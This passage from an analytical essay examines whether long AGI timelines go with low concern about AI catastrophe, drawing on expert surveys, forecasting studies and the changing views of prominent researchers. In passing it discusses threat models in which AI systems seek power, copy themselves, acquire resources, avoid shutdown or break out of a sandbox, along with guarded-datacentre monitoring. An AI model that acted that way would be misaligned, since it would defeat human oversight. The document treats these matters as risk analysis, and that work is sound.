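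The wording of the risk question probably weakened the correlation. The question covered extinction and disempowerment from any cause, and attendees understood disempowerment differently. One did not count a future in which humanity's considered preferences still had a major influence as disempowerment. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given quite different numbers.

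Attendees' timelines were more clearly connected with what they wanted to work on. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending fewer. But 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for another danger, that people will use AI to seize power and perhaps hold it permanently, so the difference may not reflect a sharp drop in concern. The organisers also asked what the field should do more or less of "on the current margin", so anyone who took the total budget as fixed had to cut something, however worried they were about it.

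### A larger sample with shorter timelines

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey about seven times as large, with 421 respondents. It asked them to forecast what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, helped to analyse the answers. Respondents also gave a date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. The question about outcomes is closer to conditional risk than the question at the summit, because it assumes that the machines exist.

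Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Epoch AI's main write-up gives dates and risks separately, but the totals still limit how closely the two can go together. If every person who expected the machines by 2030 put the risk above 10%, they would make up 50 of the 75 percentage points. The other 25 would have to come from people with later dates:

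$$P(\text{after 2030 and risk over 10\%}) \ge 0.50 + 0.75 - 1 = 0.25$$

So if the same people answered both questions, at least half of those who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 still saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

This sample also overrepresents people who are concerned about AI, because most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. A "late" date in this sample usually meant the 2030s. Of the respondents who had worked on or studied AI, 80% had five years' experience or less.

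In the survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores on tests such as FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. But Epoch AI points out that someone can have a long timeline without expecting slow progress on such tests, if they think the tests are a poor measure of progress towards human-level machines. It describes this as a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*.

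Broader groups have answered questions about both timelines and risk. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and weeks later it answered questions about major risks for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The research group AI Impacts has asked thousands of published AI researchers about both. Matching each person's AGI date to their own risk estimate would test the link better than either of the surveys above.

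### Experts who say AGI is too far away to worry about

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed more of the people the summit survey left out. ("P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

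Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These six are the most relevant to timelines and concern. The last three columns give average ratings.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
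| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The first two rows look contradictory, because 42% and 77% add up to 119%. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19% of them agreed with both, which is at least 45% of those who said AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

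These people may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. One respondent said that catastrophic risk comes from slow structural harms such as fake news and rising inequality, and that the biggest misconception was that it comes from rogue AI. Another doubted that neural networks would ever produce AGI but thought people could certainly use AI tools where they didn't belong, for example by putting a neural network in direct control of a vehicle. Others may have agreed that somebody should be concerned without being very concerned themselves.

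The statement about AGI being too far away also combines a date with a judgement about whether to worry. Byrnes would presumably disagree with it because he thinks a distant AGI is well worth worrying about. Jensen Huang, who complains about talk of doom, would have to disagree too because he thinks AGI has already arrived. Their ratings would be similar even though their dates and levels of concern are far apart. Anyone who agrees with the statement has already said they aren't worried about AGI, so it would be surprising if their answers didn't correlate with other signs of low concern. Field calls the answers "highly correlated with other beliefs" but leaves the statement off the diagram of the survey's strongest correlations.

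That diagram includes a question about timelines, but Field asked when people *should* build AGI, with options from "never" to "as fast as possible", not when they expected it. More concerned respondents preferred later dates. Those who thought people should build AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off, while those who thought people should never build it gave 1.8. Field writes that timelines correlate strongly with views on how serious the risk is, but this shows only that people who fear AGI would like it to come later, and is not evidence about their forecasts.

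Field thinks the real divide among experts is between two views of AI. Some see it as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn off any that misbehave, and that the risks are overstated. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent and tend to think that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

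Byrnes and LeCun had roughly similar timelines, but this divide separates them. LeCun doesn't fit the tool view perfectly, because he wants to build systems that plan towards objectives, but he does expect people to control them.

Some of the statements nearly repeat each other, so they were likely to correlate. For example, someone who thinks AIs will be tools without goals has little reason to doubt that people can switch them off. Correlations also don't show how many people are firmly in either camp. The academics' average ratings on the statements about tools, switching AIs off and exaggeration were all close to 3, the neutral midpoint.

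The comparison between professions rests on very few people. Industry respondents were slightly less likely than academics to say that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and slightly more likely to say that the risks were overstated. This would be a good example of people with shorter timelines and less concern if it held up, but the averages fit a group of 14 industry respondents, and differences of 0.3 in a group that small could easily be chance. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

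Field also tested whether the less worried experts hadn't encountered the arguments. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. This could be because learning about the problem makes people worry, or because worried people go and read about it.

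In an experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to show that the readings had any effect. A five-minute excerpt is a weak test, and only 87 people continued past the reading, but the result gives some reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains much.

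The main limit on all of Field's results is that nine out of ten people didn't respond. Experts already interested in AI safety probably had more reason to respond. If so, 77% is too high for the profession as a whole. The low response rate matters less for the finding that many people combine "too far away" with "should be concerned", because that only requires a fair number of such people to exist.

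### Skeptics and worried experts who agree that AGI is coming

The Forecasting Research Institute studied far fewer people in much greater depth. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI and had them work on the disagreement for eight weeks, a method it calls adversarial collaboration. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

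The groups defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to AGI. They defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is below $1 trillion a year. They also forecast a broader set of severe harms, which also included the death of half the population and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10. Most of the figures below come from the full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

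| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm from AI at any time up to 3023 | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

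(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because each is a separate median.)

The first two rows are the clearest evidence in these studies that a forecast of AGI doesn't determine a risk estimate. The skeptics thought powerful AI by 2100 was slightly more likely than the worried experts did. But dividing each group's chance of catastrophe by its chance of powerful AI gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the worried experts, about 170 times as high.

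These forecasts don't show when within the century each group expected powerful AI. The skeptics may have expected it much later, which would leave less time before 2100 for anything to go wrong. Their forecasts for the period after 2100 suggest that timing mattered to them. They expected most of the severe harm to come in that period, and over a thousand years the two groups came close to agreeing.

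The last row of the table covers the timeline that matters here, which is when AI would become as dominant over people as people are over other species. The worried experts expected this by about 2045. The median skeptic put it at 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics said never. The skeptics expected such a long gap after powerful AI partly because a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would be slow to gain the physical abilities it would need to accumulate power in the physical world, and that it might run short of useful training data. The worried experts replied that AI could act through people or computer systems without needing robots, and that human-level AI would quickly speed up AI research.

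One skeptic said they would have had a substantially different view of the risk if the question had been about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century instead of this one. Another thought people could probably build AI capable of inventing extinction-level technology at some point, but probably not in the next 77 years. For these two, a long timeline did lead to low concern about this century, but it was a timeline for AI far beyond AGI.

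A rough calculation suggests how much of the gap the difference in timelines could explain. If each group thought that AI was equally likely to become dominant in any given year until it happened, a median date of 2045 would imply about a 91% chance by 2100, and a median of 2450 about 12%. The first is nearly eight times the second, which leaves a factor of about 20 in the catastrophe estimates unexplained. But the skeptics probably didn't spread the chance evenly, because they expected long delays first. If they put the chance of AI dominance by 2100 at about 0.5%, the difference in timelines could explain the whole gap.

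But the date of dominance depends on whether people keep control of AI as well as on how the technology develops, so someone who thinks they will keep control must give a late date or say "never". Some skeptics expected AI to stay more like a tool, or thought that human institutions and other AIs would keep it in check. The median skeptic also gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not widely deployed it, perhaps because of the cost or a collective decision. The worried experts gave this 4%. These reasons to think that AI will be safe also push the date back, so in these cases low concern explains the late date.

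Rosenberg and colleagues treat dangerous goals as a separate source of disagreement. The worried experts thought a sufficiently advanced system would very probably develop goals that led it to harm people, either deliberately or as an acceptable side effect of pursuing something else. The skeptics tended to think this was possible but not likely. They put the chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.02%, compared with 12% for the worried experts. This disagreement would remain even if both groups had the same timeline for superintelligence.

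A more general attitude may shape both people's timelines and their concern about risk. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Someone who expects slow change will probably give a late date for AI dominance and a low probability of sudden catastrophe, without inferring the second from the first. A survey that measured both would find a correlation, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that long timelines cause low concern.

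The 30% and 40% estimates over a thousand years cover severe harms that humanity could recover from, so the groups may still disagree about the chance of extinction. For the period before 2100, the skeptics gave a higher probability than the experts to one of these harms, a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI (4% against 2%).

The definition of existential catastrophe also leaves out the comfortable loss of control that Karpathy fears, so the skeptics' 0.12% estimate doesn't cover that outcome. If they really put the chance of AI dominance by 2100 at 12%, that would be a hundred times their estimate for catastrophe, though some participants didn't think dominance would necessarily be bad.

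The study also had only 22 participants. The organisers chose them for their opposing views, so the study can help explain an extreme disagreement but can't show how common either view is. The participants made their forecasts in the spring of 2023, long before AI agents could do a day's work by themselves.

### Would faster progress worry the skeptics?

To test whether the skeptics' low estimates depended on expecting slow progress, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how their estimates would change if particular things happened by 2030. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects made little difference to the disagreement.

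Some skeptics had named robots as a reason for thinking catastrophe was far off. Participants forecast how likely it was that, by 2030, an AI with general robotic skills would be able to follow instructions and assemble a complicated model car. One skeptic thought this was 75% likely but gave a 1.1% chance of catastrophe whether it happened or not. One worried expert thought it was only 33% likely and would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 17.5% to 21% if it happened.

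Participants also estimated the chance that world output would grow more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median worried expert put it at 43% and the median skeptic at 2%. After weeks of studying the question, they disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. The eight argued that people could get that much useful work out of AI only if they had it under control.

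By contrast, the median skeptic would raise their risk estimate about tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR or a similar group concluded by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But they put the chance of that happening at only 1%. That forecast looks low since the Hugging Face hack, though breaking out of a sandbox is a much lesser feat than surviving attempts to shut a system down.

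The worried experts thought such a finding was much more likely. Some would have found it reassuring, because it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time. Settling the question by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried expert.

The skeptics were also more concerned than their low risk estimates suggest. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another objected to being called a skeptic and considered themselves concerned about the risk. A third thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

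## When timelines shorten, does concern rise?

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked skeptics how faster progress would change their risk estimates, most kinds of progress made little difference. The question is no longer hypothetical, because many insiders have shortened their timelines since 2023. If a calm insider's concern didn't rise when their timeline shortened, the long timeline probably wasn't what kept them calm.

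### Which estimates should move

A shorter timeline raises some risk estimates automatically and doesn't affect others. Suppose that in 2023 someone moved their median date for AGI from 2060 to 2047 but kept their conditional risk at 5%, and that they thought AGI was equally likely to arrive in any given year until it did.

| Chance of catastrophe | Median of 2060 | Median of 2047 |
|---|---|---|
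| Within 10 years | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Within 100 years | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| At any time | 5% | 5% |

The ten-year figure rises by nearly half, so this person could become much more alarmed about the next decade without changing their mind about AI itself. For the last figure to rise, they would need another reason, such as believing that people will now have too little time to prepare or learning something that makes AI look more dangerous.

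### Hinton in 2023 and since

Geoffrey Hinton long believed that AI would not seriously threaten people for at least 30 to 50 years, according to 立平坐看云起's Chinese profile *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (2026). In 2023 he left Google to talk freely about the risks, and he now described the threat as 5 to 20 years away. So far, this is what we would expect if long timelines imply low concern, since he had been calm because the danger seemed distant and became worried once it seemed closer.

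But he also changed his mind about what AI is. He had always thought the brain was better than any machine, but early in 2023 he concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was merely smaller. He had thought of neural networks as doing statistics on data, but GPT-4 could reason through several steps and explain jokes. He also came to believe that systems smarter than people would seek more control, because control helps them reach their goals. His new view of digital intelligence is a reason to expect AGI sooner, while his belief about control is a reason to expect it to be dangerous whenever it comes.

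Hinton put the chance of a catastrophe at about 10% in 2023 and raised his estimate a year later, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). In October 2026 he told the Guardian that AI had a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity in the coming decades. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, had already listed the same range for him.

Over the same period Hinton seems to have come to think there is less time. In the Guardian interview he said people have only a few years to get used to no longer being the only intelligent life in the world. In November a Danish newspaper ran Sanganee's (2026) story, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, under the headline that AI will kill us in three years. The caption quotes something milder, that these things are becoming smarter than us and that we really must worry. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) of Forbes Australia also wrote of a "three-year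 alarm bell" after Hinton and Paul Christiano spoke in Toronto that week.

Hinton could have become more concerned as his timeline shortened, even though his risk estimate stayed at 10–20%. A threat 5 to 20 years away already fell within "the coming decades", so bringing it closer adds little to the total. Hinton also says that he isn't really making a prediction. When Jensen Huang complained that the number had no basis in science, Hinton answered that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. He gives the number to convey that the risk is serious, so he has little reason to adjust it each time his timeline changes. His actions may be more informative. In October 2026, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

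### Bengio's shorter timeline

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in the same year. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he said that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that progress in generative AI had convinced them it could be a few years or decades away. The short end of that range, around five years, worried him most because people would need longer than that to prepare.

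Bengio is better evidence than Hinton that a shorter timeline can itself cause concern, because he gave the lack of time as a reason for his concern. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as 20%. He has remained concerned. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI that is safe by design, and in February 2026 he published the second International AI Safety Report, which he chairs.

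Neither man had a well-known risk estimate before 2023, so nobody can say how much their view of the risk conditional on AGI changed. They may have become more convinced that AGI would be dangerous, or they may always have thought so and seen no reason to dwell on it.

### What changed for Patel

Dwarkesh Patel once put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the summary of a Limitless Podcast interview. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

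AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. He recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a high school competition in 2024. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. Patel accepts that AI is much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories, but he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because an AI company mostly wants to know whether a training method works, and it can find out by running it.

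Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and he didn't give up this objection to short timelines. On 24 November he still said it was "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He now expects AI to automate AI research first, and the resulting systems to automate the rest.

Almost all of this evidence is about the speed of AI progress. A proof of a theorem doesn't show whether the system that found it would obey people once it was more capable than they are. Patel's case is therefore close to an ideal test of whether a shorter timeline raises concern by itself, but he hasn't given estimates of the risk from before and after he changed his date. Two weeks later, he reported that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on the need for a sensible plan, but that was his guests' view, and it is about urgency rather than the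 likelihood of disaster.

His choice of subjects suggests that he feels more urgency. Three days after the essay, he published an interview with Christiano about AIs that could overthrow the government, and then a debate about what to do next. But podcasters follow the news, and he had already pressed Karpathy about loss of control in 2025, when his timeline was longer. His timeline has clearly shortened and he probably feels more urgency, but it is unknown whether his estimate of conditional risk has changed.

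### LeCun and Ng stayed calm

LeCun is a weak counterexample to the idea that concern rises as timelines shorten, because his own timeline hasn't clearly shortened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his risk estimate as below 0.01%, and he was still unconcerned about extinction in 2026. His view of current AI did change, but his concern didn't rise when he conceded its success in mathematics and software. That is what one would expect if he is unconcerned because he believes intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate.

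Ng fits less well with the idea that long timelines keep people calm. Between 2015 and 2023 he stopped citing AGI's distance as his reason for dismissing AI risk, yet he was still at least as dismissive. Perhaps his later arguments convinced him, or perhaps distance was never his main reason and he would have found AI takeover implausible whenever he expected AGI to arrive.

### The AI Impacts surveys

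Personal accounts of changing one's mind come from people who changed, but the AI Impacts surveys also include people who didn't. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. The 2022 round had 738 respondents from two of those venues.

Both rounds asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider when this would be feasible, not when people would adopt it, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. A later question asked them to assume that such machines will exist at some point and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human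 extinction". Other questions asked directly for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad outcome: median | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome: mean | 14% | 9% |
| Share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
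| AI causes extinction or disempowerment: median | 5% | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment: mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Same, through people's inability to control AI: median | 10% | 10% |
| Same, through people's inability to control AI: mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The forecast date moved 13 years closer in 14 months, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. None of the median risk estimates changed, and the average estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome fell.

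This is good evidence that a shorter timeline doesn't automatically make researchers think AI is more dangerous. It is weaker evidence that their concern didn't rise, because none of the questions in the table would detect increased worry about the next ten years. One question assumes that the machines exist and the others have no deadline, so they correspond to the last row of the earlier calculation, where changing the date makes no difference. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a version limited to the next 100 years, but there is no 2022 figure to compare it with.

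Respondents' expectations about what would follow high-level machine intelligence also hardly changed, even though they expected it to arrive sooner. In both years, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after that arrival, and a 60% chance after thirty years.

### How far the two surveys are comparable

The two rounds asked nearly identical questions, but mostly of different people. If half the respondents had become more worried and half less, the median could have stayed at 5%. People also like round numbers, which makes a median of 5% sticky. The means are more sensitive, but only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022. From the spread of the answers, the change in its mean was

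$$0.5 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{22.1^2}{149} + \frac{23^2}{1321}} = 0.5 \pm 3.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

So the data can't rule out an average rise of about four points, which would be roughly a quarter of the 2022 figure.

The dates are also less certain than they look. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which they would give a certain probability, and the other half for the probability by a certain year. The first group's answers put even odds 17 years away, and the second group's put them 34 years away. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift. A third wording, about the automation of all occupations, gave 2116. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the headline dates depend on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each answer and combine the curves. The shift is probably real, because even the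 later 2023 answer, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 figure of 37.

Survey results also depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the extinction question. AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting people worried about AI by mentioning only the future of AI progress in its invitation, and about 15% of recipients took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, reports that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

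The FAQ also contains a little evidence for a link between shorter timelines and greater concern. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the others, by 11 years in 2023, and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. However, the groups also differ in many other ways.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon". The latest published results were then still from the 2023 round, and much has happened since. For example, respondents in that round expected to wait 27 years for even odds that AI could solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, but it took three.

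A survey from the autumn of 2026 suggests that researchers' concern has now risen. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% chose faster progress. The questions differ too much for the gap to measure a change, and someone can want a slower pace because of jobs or misinformation. But if timelines alone changed researchers' views on pace, one would expect a shift in this direction.

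### One surprise can move both beliefs

Even when someone's concern rises as their timeline shortens, the shorter timeline may not have caused the concern. Hinton is the clearest example. In 2023, after seeing what GPT-4 could do, he drew one conclusion about how soon machines would overtake people and another about what those machines would be like. If he had learned that AGI was still 40 years away, he might still have believed that it would seek control, and worried for his grandchildren.

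The surprise alone was not enough to raise concern, however. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two famous open letters about AI risk all appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the typical researcher's timeline shortened without a rise in concern. This may be because most respondents, unlike Hinton, had not come to believe that AI systems would seek power. In 2023, respondents judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits, and taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not.

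Concern can also rise without a change in someone's AGI timeline. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry much more about climate change than about AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Gowers mainly argued that AI has no wants and so can't want to kill us. The conversation was never released, partly, he thinks, because he offered only the arguments that first come to mind. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), he writes that he has since read replies to those arguments, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and learned disturbing details of the Hugging Face hack. He now takes the risk more seriously, though he is still far too uncertain to recommend a position.

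Christiano's timeline has shortened a lot, but his estimate of the conditional risk has hardly changed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of catastrophe as 46%, and in November 2026 he gave 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The two figures are close, though they rest on different conditions. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He was already very worried, so the shorter timeline made the risk more urgent to him without making him more pessimistic.

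Some insiders think AI is dangerous because it is advancing so fast, so it makes less sense to separate their timelines from their concern. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI's abilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" them. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in AI she was still surprised every few months by how fast it advanced, however often she updated her predictions. Each such surprise shortens her timeline and also gives her a reason to doubt that societies can keep up, and so to worry more about AGI whenever it comes.

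## Does later arrival lower the danger?

If AI is dangerous because it is advancing too fast for people to understand or control, slower progress should make it less dangerous. A long timeline could then justify less concern about AGI itself, because AGI built in 2050 would be less risky than AGI built in 2028. The evidence, which is mostly expert judgement, suggests that later AGI would be safer but still dangerous, and that the danger depends heavily on why it came late.

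### What the expert panel forecast

The best current evidence comes from the panel whose median date for AGI is 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 339 experts who answer forecasting questions every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

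Panel members answered for two scenarios of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, which amounts to AGI.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

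The slow scenario is much safer, but a 2% risk is not negligible. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 2% chance of losing that many means 16 million expected deaths.

Smaller disasters look likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public said 35%. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

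Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever reach 10% of the population. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose protections.

A lower chance of AGI by 2100 doesn't seem enough to explain the lower figure for slow progress. If panel members thought AGI was equally dangerous in both scenarios, and certain to arrive by 2100 in the rapid one, they would have to give it only a 20% chance in the slow one to get from 10% down to 2%. That seems too low, because weeks earlier the median expert had given an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with most of that probability after 2039. Slow progress until 2030 would rule out few of the futures these experts had in mind.

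If the chance of AGI by 2100 is still about 75% in the slow scenario, the implied risk if AGI arrives is 2% ÷ 75%, or 2.7%, compared with about 10% in the rapid scenario. So the panel seems to think later AGI would be safer, by a factor of nearly four. This estimate is rough because weaker AI could also cause a catastrophe, and AGI that arrives in 2060 has fewer years to cause one before 2100. The question also leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, the outcome Karpathy fears.

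A discount that large, applied to AGI built after 2040, would lower the estimate of the century's risk from 27% to about 11% for Person B, the invented forecaster with a long timeline and a 30% conditional risk. That is still far above Person A's maximum of 2%.

### Why this doesn't measure the effect of a delay

The panel compared worlds in which AI progress turns out to be slow or rapid. It didn't forecast the effects of deliberately slowing AI down, which could be quite different.

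The panel's fivefold gap may overstate what delaying AGI would achieve. Slow progress by 2030 would be a sign that AI is hard to improve, in which case AGI would probably come later and also take longer to become far superhuman. A treaty that postponed AGI wouldn't make AI any harder to improve, so it would help only if people used the extra years well or if it also controlled what happened after AGI.

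In another way, the gap may understate the benefit of a late arrival. The scenarios describe only the world in 2030, and AGI could follow soon afterwards in the slow one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest of the panel's 2025 scenarios described something close to AGI. If that is right, the panel was comparing AGI by 2030 with AGI a little later.

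Combining the two columns into one overall risk is also hard because it requires the probability of each scenario. In 2025, the institute instead asked what percentage of panel members would eventually choose each scenario as the best match. Someone who is 70% sure that progress will be slow, and expects the panel to agree on what happened, shouldn't answer 70%. The post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses this difference, and the institute has since corrected its wording.

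### A late start, a slow passage and a slow spread

People use "slow" for three different things, each of which gives people time at a different stage.

| | What takes a long time | What people can do with the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late start | Reaching AGI | Prepare for a system they can't yet examine |
| Slow passage | Going from AGI to AI far beyond human ability | Study AGI itself and use it for safety research |
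| Slow spread | Getting AI into companies, governments and daily life | Correct mistakes while people still do most of the work |

A long timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, not of how fast AI will advance afterward. Someone could expect AGI in 2045 and superintelligence a few months later, or AGI in 2027 followed by a decade of caution. When Narayanan and Kapoor reassure people about the pace of change, they mostly mean that AI will spread slowly.

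The AI Futures Project wants superintelligence to be developed slowly. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so", instead of the single year it might take on the present course. In the scenario, the two countries pause in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts, keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the countries stop before building a true superintelligence because the guards and monitoring would not contain one.

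Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons why a later AGI might be followed by a slower transition to superintelligence. First, if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, both reaching AGI and getting from there to superintelligence take longer. Second, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and software is the fastest of these. If software progress has stalled, further progress will depend more on the two slower routes. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and both reasons rest on arguments about how AI development works, not on observations of such a transition.

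### How extra years could help

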